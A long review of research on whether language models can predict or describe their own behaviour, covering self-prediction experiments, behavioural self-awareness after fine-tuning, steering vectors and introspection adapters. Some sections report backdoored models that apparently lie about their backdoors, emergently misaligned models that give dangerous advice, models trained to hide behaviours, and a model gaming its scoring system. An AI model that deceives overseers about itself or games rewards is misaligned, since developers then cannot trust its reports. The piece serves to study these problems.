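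The wording may also have been a problem, because the questions asked GPT-4o what "you" would do even when the correct answer described a different model. In the conference version, Binder and colleagues tested this by changing "you" to "another model" throughout. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy in that comparison.

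Fine-tuning could also have made each model's behaviour more repetitive, and so easier to predict. The researchers adjusted the test questions so that responses were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the gap comes from a flaw in how the researchers trained the outside model.

### Two further tests

The training examples recorded only the most probable response to each request, so the researchers tested whether the models had also learned how likely the alternatives were. For example, the model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% would always predict "a" as the second letter if it could work out only its most probable response. If it were well calibrated, it would predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

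To measure calibration, the researchers gave the models 1,000 requests 20 times each, with some randomness in the output, and did the same with the matching hypothetical questions. They calculated the average gap between how often a property occurred and how often the model predicted it. On the second letter of animal names, the gap for Llama was 23.0 percentage points without training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. Self-prediction training had this advantage for several properties with GPT-4o, but less consistently with Llama. For instance, Llama was no better calibrated than a cross-trained model about whether its choices would favour a given ethical stance.

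The other test changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. The researchers fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the examples. In the paper's illustration, the original model continues a list of countries with "Somalia" and the changed model continues it with "China", so the correct prediction for the second letter of the response changes from "o" to "h". If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about its earlier responses, it should still have predicted "o".

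On requests where the response had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest when the model predicted whether a choice would fit an ethical stance. This is a yes-or-no property, so when it changed, every prediction had to match either the old behaviour or the new one. The model's predictions matched the new one 76% of the time. For the third letter of its response, the figures were much closer, with 24.9% matching the new behaviour and 18.3% the old. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern to GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5's results were weak.

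This makes simple memorisation unlikely. But the experiment did not include an outside model trained on the same 1,000 responses, so it is unclear how much of the new behaviour such a model could have predicted. The researchers call the evidence indirect.

### Where the models failed

Without special training, the models did poorly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%, Llama's 26.4% and GPT-3.5's 16.3%, and only GPT-4o did slightly better than a method that always guesses the most common response. These figures may understate the models' ability, because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or answered them in an unusable form, and the researchers marked all of these as wrong. Some of the improvement after training may have come simply from giving usable answers more often.

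The models also could not reliably predict properties that depended on a long response, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, what they would name the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. Evans told Filan that the team had not explored such questions enough for him to be confident that the method doesn't work on them. But a reviewer usually knows whether a review will be favourable before writing it, so the failure matters to anyone who hopes that models can report their general attitudes.

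Predictions of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, were accurate but gave no sign of privileged access. The researchers asked each model to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?". Llama was correct 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on a record of Llama's behavior, reached 76.5%, so that record was enough to predict Llama about as well as Llama predicted itself.

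Self-prediction training did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. GPT-4o's overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, was 0.47 before training and 0.48 afterwards. A version of GPT-4o that had practised similar tasks without having to predict itself scored 0.49. The only clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on a task in which a model predicts its own next output, which is almost the same as the task used in training.

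### The rephrasing objection

When the researchers posted extracts from the paper on LessWrong, some readers doubted that the models had learned anything about themselves. They suggested that fine-tuning had taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked". The question about Laos, Peru and Fiji would then become "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?". A model can answer this by choosing a country and then finding its second letter. Models can also combine steps like these on ordinary factual questions, such as when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

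This would explain the main result without any special self-knowledge. Llama's choice of country would match its earlier one because the same model chose both times, and GPT-4o would do worse because it has to learn Llama's preferences from examples. One reader compared this to fitting the same type of statistical model to two random halves of a dataset. The two fitted models will probably resemble each other more than they resemble a different type of model, even though neither is introspective.

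In reply, the researchers pointed out that the result was not inevitable, since untrained models performed badly and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage even after training. But a reader had already suggested that untrained models may treat the hypothetical as a puzzle about language models and get confused, until fine-tuning teaches them to answer the plain question. Evans later gave Filan a similar account, although he drew a different conclusion from it. He suggested that an untrained model may interpret "you" by drawing on similar passages about language models in its training data, and that fine-tuning directs it towards its own response.

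The researchers also argued that the task is more than a rephrasing, because "Togo" and "o" are different outputs and the model has to compute the second from the first. This does not answer the objection, which already includes that computation.

Their better argument is about where the information comes from. Two capable models with the same facts should agree on who the president's mother was, but they may continue a list of countries differently after Fiji. GPT-4o could not work out Llama's choices even from tens of thousands of examples, so when Llama gives the correct letter, it is using information that GPT-4o did not get from those examples.

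In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism much like the one the readers described, which they call self-simulation. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and they suggest that earlier layers compute the response while later ones compute a property of it. If asked for the second letter of the word that would follow "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute "Fuji" in an intermediate layer and then the letter "u", without ever outputting "Fuji". They did not look inside the models to check this.

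The disagreement is thus mostly about whether this process counts as introspection. The researchers defended the label by comparing the process to the trolley problem, where saving several people means causing one death. Someone who imagines facing that choice may learn something about their own values from what they would do. Similarly, a model that works out whether its choice would favour profit derives a fact about its own tendencies. The comparison works better for profit than for the second letter of a country's name, but in both cases the model could compute the property without representing the choice as its own.

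The rephrasing account also fits the other results. A model that chooses an animal and then finds its second letter will produce "a" and "e" in roughly the right proportions without having learned those proportions separately. If fine-tuning changes which country it chooses, the letter changes too. Long responses are hard to predict because the model can't compose a whole film review before it outputs its first word. Performance on other tests of self-knowledge doesn't improve because the training never required self-knowledge.

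A better test would use cases where what a model would output differs from its answer to the plain question, so that ignoring "if you were asked" would produce the wrong prediction. The sycophancy test comes closest, since a model may give one answer and then abandon it under pressure. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o on that test. This is only one test, and predicting a reply to a later message may be hard for other reasons, but the result counts against the idea that the training gave Llama a general ability to examine its own tendencies.

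The objection leaves a narrower finding, that some 2024 models could learn to predict short features of their own responses more accurately than another model trained on a large record of those responses. This meets the paper's definition of introspection, which allows any process that does not rely only on the training data, but it does not show that the models use any description of themselves.

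In the conference version, Binder and colleagues describe the comparison between models as a measurable test "closely related" to their definition, whereas in the first version they treated it as part of the definition. They also acknowledge that an outside model's failure does not prove that the fact can't be derived from the training data, since a better observer might still succeed.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reaches a similar view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. He does not think the results demonstrate explicit awareness of how the model is processing information. This seems the fairest reading of the 2024 experiments.

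### Introspect-Bench and the claim that no training is needed

If fine-tuning only removes a misunderstanding, newer models might predict themselves without it. In March 2026, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reported that they do. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, built a set of 796 test items called Introspect-Bench and used it on models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast. It contains four tasks:

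- In the word task, a model predicts a particular word of its response to a request, such as the third, without writing the response first.
- In the dilemma task, it predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning through an ethical problem in writing.
- In the prompt task, it sees one of its own responses and picks out the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
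- In the clue task, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Scores on the word task ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%, with Llama 3.3 the most accurate. On the prompt task, Grok scored 60.7% and no other named model exceeded 48%. The clue task was too easy to distinguish the models, since all of them scored above 90%. A model that did well on one task often did not do well on the others, so the average scores don't measure a single ability.

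Naphade and colleagues found that models generally predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

This comparison is less demanding than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the outside models were not trained on the model they had to predict. Without examples of how Llama continues a text, Grok has little to base its prediction on except its own response. Llama could therefore beat it just by being consistent with itself, as the rephrasing objection suggests. The result indicates that some later models are consistent in this way without special training, which the 2024 models mostly were not, but it does not show that they have information about themselves that a well-informed observer could not learn.

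The dilemma task is more interesting because the model has to predict the outcome of a long process. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models, including two of those tested, disagreed strongly. Each tested model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, which gave an average probability for each action. It also gave an immediate answer and separately predicted what it would conclude after reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the prediction was much closer than the immediate answer to the eventual conclusion.

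The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation for this apparent knowledge of a future decision. The prediction prompt includes a notice that the model is about to reason in detail and an instruction to consider its biases. This could lead to a more considered answer, which would be closer to the conclusion the model reaches after reasoning. A useful control would be a prompt that asks for a careful but immediate answer and doesn't mention the model's future self.

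The researchers' study of the mechanism supports the same conclusion. They examined attention in Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internal workings they could inspect. Attention determines how much each part of a text influences the next output. When the model predicted its later decision, its attention in one late layer was spread more widely over the dilemma than when it answered immediately. Transferring this wider pattern to the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's preference between the two actions. Naphade and colleagues call this "attention diffusion" and suggest that it produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. A broader analysis would explain a better answer to the dilemma as readily as it would explain introspection.

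Another of their experiments shows how self-prediction could arise without deliberate training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50, then asked it what its first or second word would be. Fine-tuning made it better at giving the assigned words, even though it had never trained on questions about its own responses. The researchers explain that the model had linked each question to a word and gave the same word when asked about its response. This is very close to the process readers of *Looking Inward* had proposed on LessWrong.

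Several errors in the paper also make its results harder to rely on. In the main text, the model has to predict a word anywhere from the first to the tenth, but the appendix gives a range from the first to the third. The range matters because a model can predict its first word almost by starting to answer. The results table also lists "Self Introspection" among the named models, with an average near the middle, and the discussion does not explain this row. The reference for the paper's closest precedent has placeholder letters in its identifier and credits Kadavath and colleagues with a 2024 study whose description closely matches *Looking Inward*.

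### Related tests from 2026

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found evidence of an advantage, although it tested explanations rather than direct self-predictions. A model explained its own behaviour, and models from other families explained the same behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone. The researchers then measured how much each explanation helped a separate model predict what the original model would do. Self-explanations consistently helped more, even when the outside explainers were stronger models.

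Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the original model could see. But the researchers also found a significant advantage in Gemma 3, the one family they tested that does not produce such reasoning. As in Introspect-Bench, though, the outside models had not trained on a large record of the original model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the full design from *Looking Inward* on two 8-billion-parameter models, training both on claims about how each of them behaves. The outside model predicted the original model's behaviour as well as the original model did.

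## Can a model describe a behaviour it learned by fine-tuning?

In self-prediction tests, researchers ask a model about its response to one request at a time. In January 2025, three months after *Looking Inward*, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, which examines whether a model can describe general tendencies it learned by fine-tuning. Owain Evans supervised this paper too. He told Filan that much of the work on the two papers happened at the same time, so the second was not a response to the first.

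### Risky choices and a description in words

In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on gambles where the recorded answer is always the riskier option and no example mentions risk. Some examples involve money, while another might offer a small house for certain or an even chance of a big one. After training, the researchers check that the model also takes the risky option on new questions. They then ask it to describe itself in a separate conversation that contains no choices, so it cannot infer its preference for risk from its earlier answers. According to Evans, the models described themselves as risk-taking or bold.

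Unlike the models in *Looking Inward*, these models had no practice in answering questions about themselves. All of their fine-tuning consisted of choices.

The researchers also used a game called "Make Me Say", in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. As Filan points out, the training transcripts left out the moment when the partner says the word. A model therefore had to work out its secret word from the conversations leading up to that moment. *Internal experience machines* includes playing this game among the policies that the models could describe.

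For a third task, the researchers trained models to write code that had security flaws and not to warn the user. When asked about their limitations, these models reported that they sometimes wrote vulnerable code, and they occasionally named the type of flaw. They also rated their own alignment much lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the original model rated its own.

This low score puzzled Betley, because writing flawed code seemed a narrow fault. He asked the model questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers were shocking. It told a bored user to take a large number of sleeping pills, and it chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave badly in general. They had not intended to create this problem or yet looked for it, and they found it because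 of the model's self-description. That is a practical reason to ask models about themselves, however the answers come about.

### What the training examples already reveal

Evans does not rule out that a description of this kind may come from out-of-context reasoning. He told Filan that another model could easily infer from the same training data that a model trained on it would take risks. He mentioned one experiment in the paper that might test for introspection in the stricter sense of *Looking Inward*, but called its results "a bit equivocal" and said that overall "we don't really know".

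Filan suggested an even simpler explanation, that the model may have learned only that risky choices are normal and so would describe anyone, including itself, as risk-taking. The researchers had some evidence on this because they had also asked models to describe "my friend Alice", an unknown person. Models trained only on the assistant's risky choices tended to call Alice risk-taking too.

When the training data also included other characters' choices, such as cautious ones by Alice, the model described Alice as cautious and itself as risk-taking. Evans concluded that models have some general understanding of the assistant character that "you" refers to. Filan doubted that this added much, since a model could presumably learn to take risks when a prompt mentions red and to play safe when it mentions blue, and "you" and "Alice" could work as cues in the same way. Evans largely agreed. He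 said that fine-tuning data can contain a hidden pattern, which the model tends to learn and can often put into words. In his view, these patterns differed from those in earlier work because they mattered more for safety.

The researchers also tested whether models could report a backdoor, a change in behaviour that depends on an irrelevant feature of the prompt. For example, a model might take risks only when the user begins with a greeting. They asked each model whether its behaviour depended on such a feature, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". For comparison, they trained other models on nearly the same data, but placed the greetings at random so that they had no connection with risk.

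On average, the models with backdoors gave "yes" a higher probability than the comparison models did. The comparison was well designed because greetings and risky choices appeared equally often in both groups' training data. But Evans doubted that the effect was robust. Results sometimes differed considerably between training runs on identical data, and he could imagine the effect disappearing if the questions changed.

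Models with a backdoor for insecure code, by contrast, tended to deny having it. Their answers changed when the prompt threatened severe penalties for lying, which Evans considered some evidence that they had been lying before. He also found these results confusing, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. If fine-tuning makes a model more deceptive, its self-description also becomes less reliable, and this is a case where developers especially need an accurate one.

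### Reporting preferences as numbers

Only a few words could sensibly describe a series of choices between gambles and certainties, so a model can arrive at "risky" without precise knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini numerical preferences and tested whether the models could report the numbers.

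They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area or ceiling height for flats. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. An option's score was

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅,

where ω₁ is the weight of the first attribute, o₁ is the option's value on that attribute after rescaling, and so on. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

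Both models trained on the same 5,000 examples, 50 choices for each decision-maker, and none of the examples contained the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices on behalf of each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The correlation between these learned weights and the original ones was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so the models had learned the preferences well but not exactly.

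In separate conversations, the models received more choices of the same kind, but had to report how heavily they weighed each attribute instead of choosing. The researchers averaged ten reports per decision-maker and compared the averages with the learned weights. They also put the questions to the models before fine-tuning, to see whether common sense would be enough to guess the answers.

To train the models to report more accurately, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned them again on correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They then tested whether this training helped the models report preferences they already had, using 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights inferred from their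 choices.

| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

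Common sense does not explain the reports of learned preferences, since the original models' reports had almost no relation to those preferences. The trained models also score close to the best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people in similar experiments, about 0.80.

The model could still have inferred the weights from its training data. The researchers calculated each set of learned weights from 50 choices, and the training data also contained 50 choices for each decision-maker, so an outsider with that data could have done the same calculation. The prompts also told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, so its reports might be better described as knowledge of a character than of itself.

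The results for existing preferences are harder to explain this way, because the fine-tuning data contained nothing about preferences such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. But common sense is much more useful here, since a model's untrained choices probably resemble what most people want. A good guess about people would therefore also be a fairly good report. Practice may just have taught the models to express such guesses on a scale from −100 to +100. Researchers could check this by testing whether GPT-4o-mini's reports predict GPT-4o's preferences as well as GPT-4o's own reports do.

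*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows why this kind of control matters. It studied behaviours models already had, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at 0.24 on average. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their predictions did about as well, at 0.28. Cereal preferences may be different, but without a similar control it is unclear how much of the 0.71 is specific to the model.

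Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices might also have made the models tend to report the right weights without introspecting.

### One direction behind both the choice and the words

That possibility became more concrete when researchers examined what fine-tuning changes inside a model. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, moves the point in one direction, and some directions correspond to recognisable concepts.

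In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the risky-choice experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a smaller set of added weights. An adapter in a single layer worked as well as adapters throughout the model.

They then measured what this adapter added to the activations while the model processed a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter was pushing the model in nearly the same direction whatever the text was about. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian.

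Wang and colleagues also trained a single steering vector directly on the choices, without an adapter. The resulting model identified its own attitude to risk at least as well as the fine-tuned one. They propose that the original model already has a representation of risk, which it uses for many purposes. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens that representation, which makes the model more likely both to choose the gamble and to describe itself as "risky".

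On this account, the same push produces both the behaviour and the description, and the model does not observe its choices or reason from the training examples when it answers. A constant push towards risk would affect a description of anyone, which would also explain why models trained only on the assistant's choices called Alice risk-taking.

A constant push can have different effects in different contexts, so this explanation may still hold for the models that distinguished Alice from themselves, although they seem to be a problem for it. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector on a backdoor task and always added it at the same place, just before the model's answer, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They have preliminary evidence that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger, which then pushes it towards risk. They did not try this in the experiment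 with Alice, so it remains unclear whether one vector could also make a model distinguish two characters.

In the same task, they failed to reproduce the earlier finding that models can report a backdoor. Their models learned the conditional behaviour almost perfectly but were worse than the original model at reporting it, whether they were trained with ordinary adapters or steering vectors. Gemma 3 12B may not have been capable enough, but the failure adds to Evans's own doubts about how robust the effect is.

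### How little training is needed

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (November 2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues extended this work to insecure code and "Make Me Say". They first looked for the smallest adapter that would produce a correct self-description.

An adapter's size depends on its rank. If *W* is a table of the model's original weights and *x* is the input to a layer, the layer with an adapter computes

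h = (*W* + (α/r)*BA*)*x*,

where r is the rank and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. With a rank of 1, *A* reduces the whole input to a single number, and *B* is a single direction. The adapter can therefore do only one thing, which is to add more or less of that direction.

The researchers put a rank-1 adapter in one layer and compared it with a much larger adapter across all layers. They used Gemma 2 models for the risky-choice and game experiments, and a Qwen coding model for the insecure-code experiments. They measured self-description by asking short-answer questions and calculating the share of responses that matched the trained behaviour. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and another asked the model to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. In the game, the model might have to pick its target from ten words or give a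 dictionary definition of it.

They also tried to replace the rank-1 adapter with a constant steering vector. One vector was the main direction in which the adapter had shifted the activations, and they trained another directly on examples of the behaviour.

| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game with "ring" | Game with "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
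| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter matched the large one on two tasks and came fairly close on the game. A constant vector recovered almost all of the rank-1 adapter's effect. Since a rank-1 adapter can write only along one direction, this result mainly shows that the amount it writes doesn't need to vary with the input.

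The comparison somewhat favours the small adapter, because the researchers report its best layer for each task. The questions are also easy to answer without much self-knowledge. If a vector makes the word "risk" more likely in general, the model will pass a test that asks it to choose between "risk" and "safety". The game is a better test in this respect, because defining "ring" takes more than one favoured word. The small adapter did worst on the game.

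Bozoukov and colleagues next asked whether there is a general direction for self-awareness. They trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risky choices and insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nine comparisons gave values between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one task produced correct descriptions on the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Removing from each vector any part it shared with the other task's vectors hardly changed performance.

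They conclude that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts rather than develop a unified self-awareness. This is a lot to infer from the result. The vectors for taking risks and for writing insecure code should differ because the behaviours differ, even if the model used a single process to describe both. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, describe the finding more cautiously, as a content-specific vector. The experiment shows that the two behaviours are stored separately, but it doesn't show whether the model reports them in the same way.

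### When the behaviour and the description diverge

If the same internal state leads a model to gamble and to describe itself as a gambler, the description is still true and may be useful. Researchers can test this account, because if it is right, training a model to do something should make that behaviour easier for the model to name, while training it to avoid a behaviour might make that behaviour harder to name.

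*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Training that instead rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients achieved the same compliance and reduced the score to 0.07.

The researchers think that the reward taught the model to suppress particular words rather than to follow a rule about itself. That would fit the shared-cause account, because a model trained to avoid an ingredient's name would avoid it in a list of constraints as much as in a recipe. However, they describe the failure as specific to listing constraints on request. Other self-reports were more accurate than the researchers' attempt to read the constraints from the model's activations, so the model still had some access to the constraints.

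Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's self-description changes when researchers reverse the learned behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, both of which can cause emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on the correct versions.

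At each stage, the models answered 320 provocative prompts and rated themselves on scales such as good to evil. Some self-ratings were indirect. In one, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil. The table gives average scores for the two kinds of training, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
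|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero. Across 15 models, the more harmful ones generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-rating. But after training on correct trivia answers, the models rated themselves as nearly harmless even though their answers were often harmful. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well this training had repaired the models.

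These ratings are also hard to interpret, because a misaligned model that gives villainous answers to many questions may give one when asked about its own character. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned, but argue that the reversal after retraining points to a consistent internal representation. The reversal does support that view, but it would also be expected if a general tendency to give villainous answers produced both the models' other answers and their self-ratings, since removing that tendency would change both.

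### Training models to report what they have learned

Other researchers have tried to make models' descriptions of their fine-tuned behaviour more reliable. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many copies of a model in known ways, then trained one further adapter that makes a fine-tuned copy describe how it has changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the general problem in terms of parameters. A fine-tuned copy has parameters θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where θ₀ is the original parameters and τᵢ is the change, and the adapter must correctly answer questions about τᵢ.

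Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied this method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Their training models had hundreds of different behaviours, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling, playing down fire risks, or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They first trained the adapter on correct descriptions of these behaviours, then on pairs of descriptions to teach it to favour the accurate one.

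The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. With the adapter's help, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also detected some behaviours quite unlike its training examples. For models that secretly complied with harmful requests written in code, a summary of the adapter's reports identified the problem 57.8% of the time.

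The adapter was less successful with a model that had learned 52 related habits for exploiting flaws in its scoring system. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal behind them. The adapter also produces many false reports, often describing behaviours it was trained on when the model doesn't have them.

How to interpret the earlier studies depends partly on whether the adapter adds an ability or brings out an existing one. Shenoy and colleagues favour the second view, because very small adapters also work. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a single constant vector made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent across many kinds of behaviour. This complicates Bozoukov and colleagues' picture of separate self-aware personas, because one added direction can help a model report many behaviours, even though the behaviours themselves may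 lie along different directions. The vector might improve the model's access to its behaviours, or it might just make the model more likely to volunteer something odd about itself.

Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time. This is far below the perfect scores on risky choices, probably because those questions named the subject and allowed few answers. Shenoy and colleagues consider untrained self-description unreliable.

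Their adapter was also better at describing changes than long-standing behaviour. It reported a hidden behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when they introduced the behaviour after training the adapter, but only 8% to 10% of the time when the behaviour had been present throughout. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' existing behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described the models as they had been before.

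### What a second model could show

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues gave a second model a large record of the first model's behaviour to inform its predictions. None of the main studies of learned self-description includes an equivalent comparison with a clear result. Plunkett and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, which had not seen the choices used in training. Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues compared different ways of changing a model, and Vaugrante and colleagues compared successive versions of one model. Shenoy and colleagues compared their adapter with other auditing tools and left the question of introspection, in Binder and colleagues' sense, to future work.

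The comparison is harder to design here. A second model fine-tuned on the same risky choices would become risk-seeking too, and its description of itself would be just as accurate. Researchers would instead have to present the choices as another model's and ask about that model. The second model would very likely answer correctly, as Evans expects. This would confirm that the examples contain enough information, but not that the first model inferred its description from them.

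Researchers could learn more by asking a model about something its training examples leave open. Fine-tuning does not copy a pattern perfectly. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on identical choices, but neither acquired exactly the intended preference weights. If their errors differed, researchers could check whether each model's reports match its own weights better than the other's. If both models' reports did, the result would be difficult to explain by inference from the training data, because the data were the same.

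Even if each model's reports fit its own choices best, a single internal cause could still determine both the choices and the reports, because that cause could differ slightly between the two models. To test this explanation, researchers would have to intervene inside a model, changing what drives its choices without directly changing what drives its reports, and check whether the reports change too.

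## Stricter tests of privileged access

Some readers of *Looking Inward* suggested that GPT-4o may have predicted Llama's behavior badly only because it had to learn Llama's habits from examples, while Llama already had them. It would be harder for Llama to predict itself better than a near-copy could, since the near-copy would share most of those habits from the start.

### Comparing a model with its close relatives

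In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald included such relatives. They tested knowledge of grammar, because researchers can measure it without asking the model anything. Take two sentences that differ by one word, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model gives every sentence a probability, and the difference

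log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

shows how strongly it prefers the first sentence when it writes. The researchers compared this with the model's stated preference, which they measured by asking, for example, which of the two is the better English sentence. If a model answers by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's.

They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and gave them no special training. They kept only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because a pair that every model gets right can't reveal self-knowledge. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were very closely related, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting values.

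The models usually chose the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their stated preferences or by their probabilities. But the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences did not match its own probabilities reliably better than they matched those of other models in the same family. The correlation was lower only between unrelated models, by about 0.03. In a second experiment, models had to say which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were grammatical nonsense or random words, where no answer is correct and models have less reason to agree with each other. There, too, the models had no special insight into their own probabilities.

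Song, Hu and Mahowald argue that the measure Binder and colleagues used is too lenient because it ignores how similar the two models are. When a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, this more strongly suggests privileged access if the two models are similar. They also point out that the models in *Looking Inward* had been trained to predict themselves, which leaves open whether the ability appears without such training.

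Their own study has weaknesses too. One analysis adjusts for how similar each pair of models is, measured by the correlation between their probabilities, and tests whether a model still has an advantage in predicting itself. A perfect introspector would fail this test. If a model's statements matched its own probabilities exactly, the statements' correlation with another model's probabilities would equal the similarity between the two models, for example 0.9 for a close relative and 0.5 for a distant one. Their correlation with the model's own probabilities would be 1, which is also the model's similarity to itself, so the adjustment would remove the whole advantage. The very low correlations in the study do rule out perfect introspection, and the comparison with models from the same family is better evidence, because those models' probabilities differed measurably from the model's own.

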